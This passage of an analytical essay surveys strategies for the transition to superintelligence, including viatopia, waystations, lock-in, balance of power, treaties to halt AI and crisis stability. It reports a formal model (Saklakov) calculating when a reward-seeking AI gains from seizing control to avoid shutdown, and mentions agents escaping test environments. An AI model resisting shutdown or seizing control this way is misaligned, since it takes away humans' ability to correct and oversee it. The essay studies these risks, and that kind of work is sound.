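Popper's other objections to utopian planning are political. People agree more readily that hunger is bad than on what a perfect society would be like, and Popper thought there was no rational method for settling disputes about ultimate ends, so utopians would end up settling them by force. Rebuilding a society also takes longer than a lifetime, so it requires a strong central power for decades. Rulers committed to a blueprint tend to treat complaints as obstruction, so they do not find out whom the plan is hurting. The next generation may not want the society its parents suffered to build. Popper did not mind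 if a reformer privately hoped for an ideal world, but he thought living people had a claim not to be made miserable for the sake of it.

A piecemeal approach to AI would mean stopping agents from escaping their test environments this year and dealing with next year's failures when they happen. The futurist Kevin Kelly defends a similar outlook, which he calls protopianism.

In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research nonprofit Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill sees much merit in solving problems as they come but thinks this approach is insufficient for the transition to superintelligence. He expects many huge problems to arrive together, so people will need a way to rank them. They will have to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down and invest in security and coordination. MacAskill thinks solving problems as they come cannot settle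 this, or might settle it badly by favouring quick gains over humanity's long-term prospects.

Rob Wiblin questioned this when he interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, in February 2026. Wiblin said that if AI might kill everyone soon, that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that the piecemeal approach offers no way to judge that one problem matters much more than another. That second claim goes too far as a criticism of Popper, because his rule is to begin with the greatest and most urgent evils, and human extinction would surely be near the top of the list.

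Popper's reliance on learning from mistakes is harder to defend. Ord argues in *The Precipice* that trial and error, humanity's usual way of managing risk, does not work for existential risk (quoted by the economist Robin Hanson in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, 2021). No one would be around to learn from the error, or able to undo it.

A defender of Popper can answer that dangerous AI systems have weaker predecessors. MacAskill himself says in the 80,000 Hours interview that a more gradual takeoff gives researchers more opportunity to learn from one generation of AI how to align the next. Piecemeal work on AI safety is therefore reasonable as long as small failures resemble the large ones that might follow. It is much less reasonable if a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to misbehave.

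### When improvement leads away from the best

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus examined a different weakness of step-by-step reform in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016). He pictures possible societies as places in a landscape, where similar societies lie close together and more just ones lie higher. On a single smooth mountain, anyone who keeps climbing will reach the top without needing to know what it looks like. But if there are several peaks, a climber can get stuck on a low one, and the way to the highest may lead downhill first.

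Suppose five arrangements in a row have values of 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9. A reformer who starts at 3 and only takes steps that improve things will stop at 5, because reaching 9 means first passing through 4 and 2. A world that grows rich on AI from a few lightly regulated companies could get stuck short of a better arrangement in the same way, if every move towards stronger international control reduced growth at first.

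The 9 is only an estimate, because people know much more about societies similar to their own than about distant ones. If there is a 40% chance that it is correct and a 60% chance that the place is really worth 1, the expected value is 4.2, so staying at 5 is better even before counting what would be lost on the descent. Gaus calls the decision between a fairly certain local improvement and an uncertain ideal "the Choice". He thought people who kept choosing the ideal would often give up real gains in justice for something they had little reason to believe in. An ideal is a useful guide only if the landscape is bumpy enough to mislead a climber and yet regular enough for estimates of distant places to be informative.

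There may also be a better option than staying at 5 or setting off blindly. Suppose people can move to 4 and survey from there whether the distant peak is real, going on if it is and returning to 5 if it isn't. The expected value is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6. If a disaster counts as zero, the survey is worthwhile as long as the chance of one during it is below about 24%.

The result depends on how accurate the survey is. If it gives the right answer 80% of the time, the expected value falls from 6.6 to 5.8. At 60% the survey is useless, because even after a favourable answer the distant peak has an expected value of 5, the same as what the reformers already had.

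### Aiming at an intermediate state

MacAskill wants societies to aim for *viatopia*, his word for a society that has not reached its final form but is "on track" for a future close to the best possible one, whatever that proves to be. He doubts that anyone can describe the best future now. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have designed perfect societies that look dystopian to later readers, and a utopia designed in the 2020s would probably look no better to people who had made more moral progress.

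But some things would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. MacAskill calls these *societal primary goods*, extending the philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. In *Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

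A viatopia would also need to keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public deliberation so that people come to accept better arguments over time. Its decision-making would help people achieve as much of what they value as possible, and its structures would be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them. MacAskill calls this list provisional.

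A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines "on track". A viatopia has an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, which is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. Taken literally, and if extinction counts as zero, this definition oddly includes a society with even odds of the best feasible future or extinction, but excludes one certain of a future 45% as good as the best. For people who reject this kind of expected-value reasoning, MacAskill offers a second definition, which requires a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically bad one. That excludes the society with even odds of extinction, and it seems closer to what the rest of the essay describes.

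In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), which is about avoiding loss of control over AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the idea to an earlier stage. He counts it as victory if humanity keeps control and gains the main benefits of superintelligence. He calls giving up some of those benefits to keep control a "costly non-failure", which he would accept if necessary.

In Carlsmith's simplified model, developers stay safe as long as their most capable system is within the range they can handle safely. Safety research widens the range, risk evaluation shows where it ends, and restraint keeps development inside it. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. The explorers need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

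A waystation is a milestone short of the final goal that current plans can aim for. Examples include a global pause, AI systems that can safely help with alignment research, much better methods for understanding what happens inside AI systems, and a standoff in which states sabotage one another's reckless projects. A plan can also aim for several waystations in turn. As Carlsmith understands it, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, want a global pause first and then people with enhanced abilities to work on the problem.

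Reaching a waystation still leaves open where to go next. Carlsmith says it should be clear why a good one makes the rest of the path much easier. By that measure, a pause alone is a weak choice, because it provides time but not a solution. An AI system that could be trusted with alignment research would be a stronger choice, but developers would have to solve part of the alignment problem before they could build it.

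In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asked whether viatopia was slightly vacuous, since hardly anyone would object to reaching a position from which good outcomes are likely. MacAskill accepted that it is mainly a framework for organising thought, but said it still leads to different decisions. A convinced utilitarian, who thinks the best future is the one with the most well-being, might build an AI that shares this view and hand the world over to it. A piecemeal reformer might rush towards AI that can end disease and poverty. Someone aiming at viatopia would accept slower progress on both to avoid locking in a bad future.

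The disagreement over concentrated power is more revealing than those examples, because few people hold either rival view in so simple a form. Many people who worry about existential risk want very few actors, perhaps only one, to control advanced AI during the dangerous period, because any additional actor might cause a catastrophe. MacAskill opposes this view, though he does not consider it insane. He argues that any single ruler probably has mistaken values, and that people who gain total power are often worse than average and seldom hear honest disagreement afterwards. If there is to be one international AI project, he would prefer that a coalition of democracies run it rather than the United States alone. Wiblin reports that MacAskill thinks any one democracy might become authoritarian but that five are unlikely to do so together.

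Aiming at an intermediate state can mean accepting a more dangerous transition in order to avoid concentrated power. Concentrated power might raise the chance of getting through the transition but lower the value of what follows, and MacAskill gives more weight to that loss of value than many of his colleagues do.

He doubts that people would all come to share the right values and act on them, even after long reflection. He wants many groups to keep some power partly so that those with different values can trade. If one group cared mostly about the Earth and another wanted to create as many happy lives as possible, the first could look after the Earth while the second settled distant star systems, and both might get nearly everything they wanted. Trade would achieve much less if both groups wanted as much of the universe as possible but disagreed about what makes a life good.

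MacAskill also mentions the possibility that a near-best future requires only technological progress and an end to obvious evils such as poverty, disease and dictatorship. Viatopia would then be of little interest, he says, because the world would probably get there anyway. Piecemeal reform would be a good enough guide.

One reader of the Forethought essay objected to its use of "we". Most people are unwilling or unable to discuss where humanity should go, the reader wrote, and the rest cannot agree, so hoping for a consensus is itself utopian. Trade is a partial answer because people can trade without agreeing about ends, but they would still need to agree on trading rules and on who starts with what. In a comment, Charbel Raphael recommends combining the approaches, with local experiments in different ways of living, a budget for the most pressing problems, and viatopia as a shared aspiration.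 The shared aspiration would be the hard part, since common values usually come from history rather than design, though the UN Charter is an encouraging precedent.

### Must the intermediate state be stable?

Before viatopia, MacAskill and Ord promoted the *long reflection*, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling other star systems. Ord makes it the second of three phases, between reaching existential security and fulfilling humanity's potential. EA Forum's *Long reflection* reports that Ord wrote of it lasting centuries or more, while MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

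MacAskill now regards the long reflection as one possible form of viatopia. In the Forethought essay, he says superintelligence could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time. A shorter reflection would be far less demanding. To have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the arrangement could have an annual risk of collapse of no more than about one in 100,000, compared with about 1% if it had to last only ten years.

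A short-lived waystation has to be able to survive a few years of shocks, but it doesn't have to suit everyone's interests forever. Suppose rival states agree to pause AI development for three years, and each grows more tempted to cheat as time passes. The pause would work poorly as a permanent arrangement, but it would still succeed if researchers solved enough of the alignment problem before it broke down.

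An arrangement designed to last 10,000 years, however, is effectively an end state. Anyone who proposes one has to explain who would enforce it and what would keep the enforcers in check, the same questions people hoped to postpone by aiming at an intermediate state. Some intermediate states can also count as end states. Convergence Analysis counts a state as an endgame if it is safe for long enough to let humanity plan, which would include Ord's second phase. A reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that the same state may be an endgame in one strategy and an intermediate step in another.

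### Can it be stable and leave options open?

Critics of the long reflection, as the EA Forum summarises them, say that its phases cannot happen in the planned order, because removing nearly all existential risk would almost certainly require large and irreversible decisions about global governance, human enhancement and settling space. Humanity was supposed to put off those decisions until it had finished reflecting.

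Hanson thinks the reflection would be even harder to arrange than the security that comes before it. Many small, local choices tend to move in the same direction, and within a few decades they add up to changes that are practically irreversible. Preventing all such changes for centuries would mean controlling a great deal of ordinary life, whereas preventing a nuclear war means stopping a few exceptional acts. He thinks only a world government could exert that much control. Felix Stocker had raised a similar worry about authoritarian institutions in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), where he also asked why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

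Ord's proposal is more modest than this criticism suggests. In the passages that Hanson quotes, he warns that a world with a single point of control could increase the danger by making global totalitarianism possible. He guesses that existential security needs only enough binding international rules to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. These rules might forbid only a few dramatic acts, such as sending out self-copying spacecraft, which would make them much easier to enforce than broader controls. But they would not stop the gradual changes that worry Hanson, so some options would still close while people were thinking.

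A contributor to the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* attributes the disagreement to values. On this account, Hanson has no strong interest in making the distant future good by present standards, so he has little reason to want a pause to protect those standards. This may well explain his lack of enthusiasm, but it does not answer his argument about how much control a pause would require.

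In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (2022), the forum writer Larks argues that even a successful pause might produce poor thinking. Historically, groups that misunderstood the world suffered for it in war and commerce. Without that pressure, ideas could spread because they are pleasant to believe or useful for demanding resources. Larks thinks this already happens more in universities, where careers depend on colleagues' opinions, than in companies, which lose money when they are wrong. If the economy stopped growing, people could get ahead only at one another's expense, and many would use moral arguments as propaganda for their own side.

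The comparison between universities and companies is only suggestive, but the worry matters because the value of waiting depends heavily on how good the answer is. In the example with the distant peak, a survey that was right 60% of the time was not worth making.

Larks also finds a conflict within the proposal. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill recommended fairly free migration, because where people choose to live is evidence of which societies are better. To prevent one culture from dominating the rest, he also suggested that international rules might stop any country from becoming too populous. But the countries that reached the limit would tend to be the ones people most wanted to move to, and closing their borders would remove that evidence.

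Larks would let economic growth and expansion into space continue during the reflection, but admits that the original proposal may not have ruled out growth. MacAskill's more recent list of societal primary goods includes abundance and technological capability, so the stagnation objection mostly doesn't apply to viatopia. But allowing growth means viatopia has to cope with the rapid, hard-to-reverse change that Hanson thinks only a world government could stop.

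In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill compares a viatopia to the US Constitution. As he remembers it, about forty people debated for roughly three months and agreed mainly on procedures. They locked in a system that allowed free debate and later change, unlike a constitution that gave absolute power to one family.

Procedures need a rule for changing them, however, and every such rule has a drawback. Suppose a world that had postponed settling the stars could go ahead only if twenty groups all agreed, and each was 90% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance of unanimous agreement would be about 12%. This is close to Hanson's fear that a small group with a veto could keep the reflection going forever, especially once people had grown used to it. Under majority rule the change would almost certainly pass, but eleven groups could then commit the other nine to something irreversible.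 Requiring fifteen or eighteen votes would protect the minority better, but would also make it easier for a minority to block the change.

Another reader of the Forethought essay would be content never to leave the intermediate state. Even eons from now, society would treat every answer about how to live as provisional and could still become something better. Supporters of this view would have to explain what could make the intermediate state last that long.

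## Would one dominant power, a balance of power or a treaty last?

For an arrangement to last for centuries, whatever sustains it has to keep working after its founders have died or changed their minds. A dominant power has to be able to stop every challenger, rivals in a balance of power have to stay close enough in strength to check one another, and members of a treaty have to catch cheats in time. Advanced AI could make it easier for a dominant power to stop challengers, but harder for rivals to stay evenly matched and for treaty members to catch cheats.

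### One dominant power

Bostrom favours a singleton, provided it is a good one, because it could solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve. Rival states build weapons that all of them would rather do without, and rival space settlers might waste vast resources to arrive first. A single authority could forbid both. It need not be an intrusive world state, since it could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy, or be a superintelligent machine that enforced a few basic rules and otherwise went unnoticed.

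He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually, partly because political units have grown from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. This trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since no international organisation has yet been able to overrule a great power. He says better surveillance would make a world authority easier to run, though wider use of cryptography could make it harder. A singleton might be "perpetually stable" if its security technology could stop every internal challenge.

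Bostrom gave that last possibility only two sentences. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, worked out how it could happen. They assumed that AGI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and asked whether an institution could then pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. It would have to preserve the goals, carry them out faithfully and protect itself from disruption.

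Writing preserves goals poorly. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma raised by new technology, because they recorded too little of their thinking. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds that understood its goals, such as AI systems or emulations of human brains, and start one up whenever it needed a ruling. The stored minds would hardly decay, because computers can correct errors by comparing copies. If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of damage, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. An earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, so the institution would also spread copies around the world and replace any it lost.

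The institution also needs someone to act on its goals. Institutions today have to use humans, who have desires of their own. A future one could use AI instead, but only if it could align the AI. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than the alignment problem AI companies face. Human-level systems would be enough, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban less reliable competitors. Founders might accept an AI whose values were only roughly right, since the alternative is a long line of human successors who each change things a little.

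An aligned system's values might still drift as it learned about the world. The institution could keep resetting its systems to an earlier, well-tested version. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies, brief each one differently and follow the majority. If an argument reliably changed the systems' values, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could forbid philosophy, or stop technological progress so that no new dilemmas arose.

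Very few natural disasters threaten the whole Earth. The worst would do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust, which a civilisation that didn't depend on sunlight could survive. Loyal AI systems would far outnumber human opponents, so they could easily watch them all. It might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving to settle space. The main remaining threats would be alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

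Finnveden and colleagues are fairly sure about storage and protection but less sure about faithful execution, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, since a society willing to stagnate completely would have few reasons to change. But they describe what would be feasible and say little about what people are likely to choose. They also assume an institution that already dominates the world, or that most of the world's military and economic powers have agreed to create. Their argument therefore gives good reason to expect a singleton to last, but almost no evidence about whether the world could reach one safely.

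### Why a tyranny would last just as well

None of these methods depends on the goals being good. Error correction preserves a dictator's wishes as accurately as a bill of rights.

The usual ways tyrannies end would also disappear. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no other countries to compare with. Coups often succeed because soldiers or police join them or stand aside, and loyal AI forces would do neither.

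Death would no longer remove a ruler who was an AI or a human kept from ageing by medicine. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Yet Anders Sandberg, a researcher on long-term risks, calculated that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If that is right, most dictators lose power in other ways, so ending coups and invasions would probably matter more than ending ageing.

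Bostrom sees the same danger. At present, if a state adopts a ruinous system, its competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate and foreign ideas may get in. Under a bad singleton, he writes, "All the eggs are in one basket." A good singleton could reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies within it.

A tyranny does more harm the longer it lasts. If it has a 2% chance of falling each year, it has an even chance of being gone within about 34 years. If the chance is only 0.001% a year, reaching an even chance takes about 69,000 years. The same 0.001% annual risk made the safer end state so attractive in the earlier comparison of crossings, but it is the main reason to fear such a durable tyranny.

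Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against all changes except those it endorses, such as the results of democratic votes or moral reflection. It would need much of the same machinery, including AI systems to judge whether a vote was fair. Whoever decided who could vote and what counted as fair might still be able to bind everyone else.

Lock-in might also happen without a clear decision. After AGI, technology and politics could change so fast that leaders would want more stability just to keep their positions and survive. At first they might try to secure only a few decades of it. Once they had built the means of enforcement, extending it by a few centuries could take little extra effort. Opponents of permanent rule would need to object early, while the measures still looked like sensible precautions.

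### What keeps rivals level

A balance of power does not make everything depend on one power, but it lasts only while no power gets too far ahead. AI rivals stay close partly because knowledge and chips spread between them. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe several ways this happens in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Spies can steal finished models or the methods used to train them, smugglers can move chips across borders, and developers publish research and release models that anyone can download.

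Nuclear weapons also help sustain a balance of power, because a country that could still retaliate after an attack would be hard to dominate even if its AI were far behind. Barnett and Scher list this among the reasons an American bid for dominance might fail, along with the possibility that automating AI research would bring too little improvement to sustain rapid progress. That second obstacle would also support a balance of power.

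Governments and companies are trying to remove some of the supports. Export controls are meant to hold a rival back. Better security at AI developers, which looks desirable under nearly every strategy, also makes it harder for the country in second place to catch up. And if AI speeds up its own development, a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. A six-month lead means about 40% more capability when capability doubles every year, but 64 times as much when it doubles every month.

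AI systems might also become powers in their own right. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies one AI system and one human authority. The system receives a reward of 1 in every period while it is running, and values each reward at 99% of the same reward one period earlier. In each period, there is a 1% chance that humans will permanently switch it off. Cooperation is then worth

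1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50.

Seizing control removes the danger of shutdown but has a one-off cost C, so it is worth

0.99 / (1 − 0.99) − C = 99 − C.

A system that cares only about its own reward therefore gains from a takeover if C is less than about 49. If humans never switched the system off, cooperation would be worth 100 and a takeover at most 99, so the motive in this example comes entirely from the threat of shutdown. Saklakov argues that peace cannot be an equilibrium when a takeover would leave the system no worse off, because humans who understood its incentives would do better to shut it down first. An aligned system would have no such motive, because it would count harm to people as a huge loss.

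Saklakov then conjectures that if any one of several AGIs would lose nothing by seizing power, it could destabilise all of them by setting off an arms race or a conflict that drew in the rest. He has not proved this, and his theorems cover only one AGI and one human authority. If the conjecture is true, a large group could be very fragile. If each of fifty AGIs had an independent 1% chance of having nothing to lose by seizing power, the chance that at least one was in that position would be about 40%.

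But the model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, and in a working balance of power the others would resist. Suppose a failed attempt ended in permanent shutdown. In the example above, even a takeover that had no downside except the risk of failure would need a better than 51% chance of success to be worth trying. Evenly matched powers might be able to keep the chance below that. The conjecture is more worrying if one system is much more powerful than the others, or if several could conspire.

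### Losing influence without a takeover

A balance of power could also last while the people living under it lost their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition could cause this without anyone seizing power.

They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Companies need workers, who spend their wages as customers, and governments need taxpayers. If AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

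Companies would be under pressure to replace people with AI even if their managers disliked it. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose ground to one that let AI decide faster. AI workers can be copied, don't get tired and have no minimum wage. Once people expected AI to take over a skill, fewer of them would spend years learning it, which would increase the need for AI. Companies that profited could spend some of their money persuading politicians and the public to allow more replacement. Military and economic rivalry between states would make it harder for any one country to hold back.

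In the milder outcome, people remain rich by present standards because they own shares or receive payments from the state, but most of the economy serves purposes unrelated to them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues do not think aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would be enough to prevent this, because a company with perfectly obedient AI would still have to keep up with its competitors.

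Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, when people also notice what is happening to them, organise and resist. He borrows an image from Alex Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. He also thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the AI arrives.

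This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to get harder as AI replaces people, because a strike works when the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early, while human work still mattered. Jedlička's own forecast gives no more reason to hope for a lasting balance of power, because he expects major social conflict and sudden changes of direction.

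### A treaty to halt development

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare an "Off Switch", the laws, institutions and equipment needed to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They hope governments will then use it to begin a Halt. A short pause of months or years would give governments time to set up a moratorium that could last for decades or even centuries. The moratorium would end when people had good reason to believe that further development would not cause a catastrophe.

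Verifying a treaty would depend mainly on monitoring chips. Training the most advanced AI takes many thousands of specialised chips, few companies can make them, and a large number in one place is hard to hide. Monitors could track where the chips were, measure how much power they used and restrict the connections between them. If something looked suspicious, inspectors could visit and check the logs. It would be harder to find out what the chips were doing, because the same data centre could run a permitted medical system one week and train a forbidden model the next. Some AI chips might also be in military facilities that governments would be reluctant to open to inspectors.

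A country that wanted to cheat would need time to build secret data centres or make its own chips. *Breakout time* is arms-control specialists' term for how long a prohibited project would take to succeed once work began. The other countries have to discover the project and stop it within that time. If breakout took twelve months, discovery eight and agreement on a response six, they would be two months too late. They could improve their monitoring, or lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, much as naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But such limits can end. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired two years later.

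Better algorithms would shorten the breakout time again. Suppose a dangerous system needed 10,000 chips when the treaty began, and researchers found ways to halve that number every year. After ten years, about ten chips would be enough. Monitors who had been watching a few huge buildings would have to check small offices, and perhaps eventually home computers. Barnett and Scher think algorithmic progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments and new ideas became harder to find. Governments could also restrict the research itself, but then they would have to monitor researchers as well as machines.

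A treaty may therefore have to become more intrusive to keep working. Barnett and Scher think central control of computing power creates a major risk of authoritarian rule, and hope that shared enforcement and equal obligations would reduce it. Without them, the treaty could turn into a singleton.

Members can also leave openly. Barnett and Scher say that a Halt must withstand changes in domestic politics better than the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States abandoned in 2018, three years after agreeing to it. A treaty is less likely to last if more of its members are indispensable. Suppose a treaty collapses if any one of ten members leaves, and each has an independent 1% chance of leaving in any year. The treaty has about a 5% chance of lasting thirty years, compared with about 55% if only two members are indispensable. A treaty that depended mainly on the United States and China might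 therefore last longer than one that many countries could wreck, although more countries would become indispensable as the necessary computing power fell.

The world has banned dangerous technologies before. Barnett and Scher cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. But they admit that technologies in comparable cases often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful up to the point where development would have to stop. The weapons convention also shows the risk of a treaty without verification, since it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme while belonging to it.

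Ending the Halt on purpose could be as hard as keeping it going. According to Barnett and Scher, nobody has even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence. If governments ended the Halt before these problems were solved, the original danger would return. If they kept it in place afterward, people would lose the benefits of advanced AI, though the Halt would be easier to undo than a tyranny as long as member governments could still vote to end it.

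### How MIRI's four scenarios end

The Halt is one of four scenarios that Barnett and Scher compare. In the US National Project, the American government races for dominance. In Light-Touch, private companies keep developing AI with little government interference. In Threat of Sabotage, states hold back one another's projects by threatening to damage them. The table gives the possible endings and Barnett and Scher's ratings of the four dangers they most want to avoid.

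| Scenario | Possible ending | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | A moratorium, then cautious development, perhaps in one international project | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | An American-led world order, or a change of course towards a Halt | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | American dominance, strong defensive technology, or an international agreement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
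| Threat of Sabotage | A stalemate that might develop into something like an Off Switch | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own, and they openly favour the Halt. They seem to have given it low scores on the assumption that it works, whereas they counted the National Project's possible failures in its scores. A treaty that collapsed after ten years could leave the world racing again, and the fairest comparison would include the chance of that.

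Most of the endings involve one dominant power or some kind of treaty. The clearest exception is defensive acceleration, which would remove the need to control anyone else's AI. Barnett and Scher doubt that this would work, because some weapons, especially biological ones, seem much easier to use than to defend against. They also doubt the agreement in the Light-Touch scenario, under which the United States and China would watch each other while both continued to improve their AI. A ban on only misaligned systems would require inspectors to recognise them, which they can't do at present.

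Barnett and Scher mostly leave open what happens after these endings. They list the world order that would follow American dominance as a subject for future research. They expect people living under a Halt to work out how to resume development, so the Halt is closer to a temporary stage than to an end state.

### The search for a good equilibrium

David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, four of the researchers who developed the idea of gradual disempowerment, have tried to get more people working on what comes after AGI. They organised a workshop on the subject in July 2025 (Schaeffer, 2025, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*). In their invitation, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they asked which good equilibria, "if any", would be stable.

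Two speakers disagreed about whether states can compete and still treat their citizens decently. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argued that competitive pressure sometimes forces states to treat their people badly. Liam Patell of GovAI, a research organisation, answered with a model in which two states can reach an equilibrium that maintains welfare. That result is encouraging for a balance between two powers, but it does not show that a larger group could reach such an equilibrium.

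Duvenaud concluded that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests would still count after AGI. He said there is "still basically no plan or positive vision out there" (Schwartz Reisman Institute, *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*). One workshop cannot show that no such path exists, and Duvenaud regretted not pressing the speakers for more precise predictions. But the participants had chosen to work on the question, so their lack of an answer is some evidence that it is hard. Participants in a second workshop that December had no good answers either, though the organisers thought they were starting to agree on how to approach the problem. For a third, planned for May 2026, the organisers asked whether any equilibria would "preserve non-competitive human values" (*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*).

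Carlsmith had explained the obstacles such values would face in his keynote at the first workshop. In a longer version, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), he accepts that human workers eventually won't be able to compete with AI, but points out that human values might still do well. A person could have an AI assistant that earned money for them and protected them, and then spend the money on whatever they cared about.

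Some competition, such as an arms race, leaves everyone worse off. Carlsmith considers this the easier problem, at least in principle, because all sides would welcome a reliable agreement to stop. It is harder to deal with a competitor whose values make it stronger. People who expect good values to survive competition often rely on what the AI researcher Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that someone with good values can copy whatever works for a rival. On this view, a person who wants to create happiness and a machine with the goal of making paperclips can gather resources in exactly the same way and differ only in how they use them.

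Carlsmith's counterexample is a "locust", which wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible. It might burn up most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Competitors who wanted the galaxy for something else could not do the same without giving up what they were competing for, and a locust would have no interest in a deal to slow down. In less exotic cases, a competitor gains an advantage by being willing to lie or exploit others, or by having no fragile human bodies to protect.

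Nobody knows how large these advantages would be. If settlers in space could easily defend what they held, slower settlers might keep a good share. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure about this. One commenter on the talk guessed that doing nothing about locusts would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value.

Carlsmith says the usual remedy is to prevent or restrict the kind of competition that such values would win. That would require an authority or agreement that binds every competitor, including any that appear later. Someone who accepts the 20% estimate, and thinks such an authority has a one-in-three chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would do better to leave the competition open.

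## Crisis stability, and the missile-defence case

An arrangement that would last may still be dangerous to build. In the 1980s the United States considered replacing nuclear deterrence with defences that could shoot down almost every incoming missile. If both superpowers had such defences, neither could destroy the other, and few people disputed that this would be better than a world where both could. But for years the defences would stop many missiles, though not enough to prevent destruction, and each side might have a stronger reason to attack during that time than before.

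### The fear of going second

The economist Thomas Schelling explained how countries that do not want a war can still have a reason to attack first. Suppose each can destroy many of the other's nuclear weapons before they are launched. In a crisis, each side's leaders have to consider that the other might attack, perhaps only because it expects to be attacked. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" as each side allowed for the other's fear, even if both sides were rational and understood their predicament.

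A simple model shows how much mutual fear could multiply the risk of attack. Suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and fear adds half of the other side's total chance of attacking. If p is the total chance for each side, then p = 0.05 + 0.5p, which gives 10%. If fear instead adds nine-tenths of the other side's chance, p is 50%, although neither side has become more hostile. Fear is likely to add more when striking first is much better than striking second.

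Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, calls a crisis stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Attacking because a state expects to be weaker later is a different motive. He defines arms-race stability as the absence of any incentive to build up nuclear forces out of fear that an opponent would gain by striking first in a future crisis.

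Acton sees these as one problem on different timescales. A government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more over several years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. According to Acton, this was part of the reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, a response to vulnerability that helped cause the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

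Arms-race stability and crisis stability are still worth distinguishing. Two countries that compete to build undetectable submarines are in an expensive arms race, but neither has much reason to fire first in a crisis. A treaty that froze two vulnerable missile forces would stop the race, but both sides would still be tempted to fire first.

### Putting a number on the temptation

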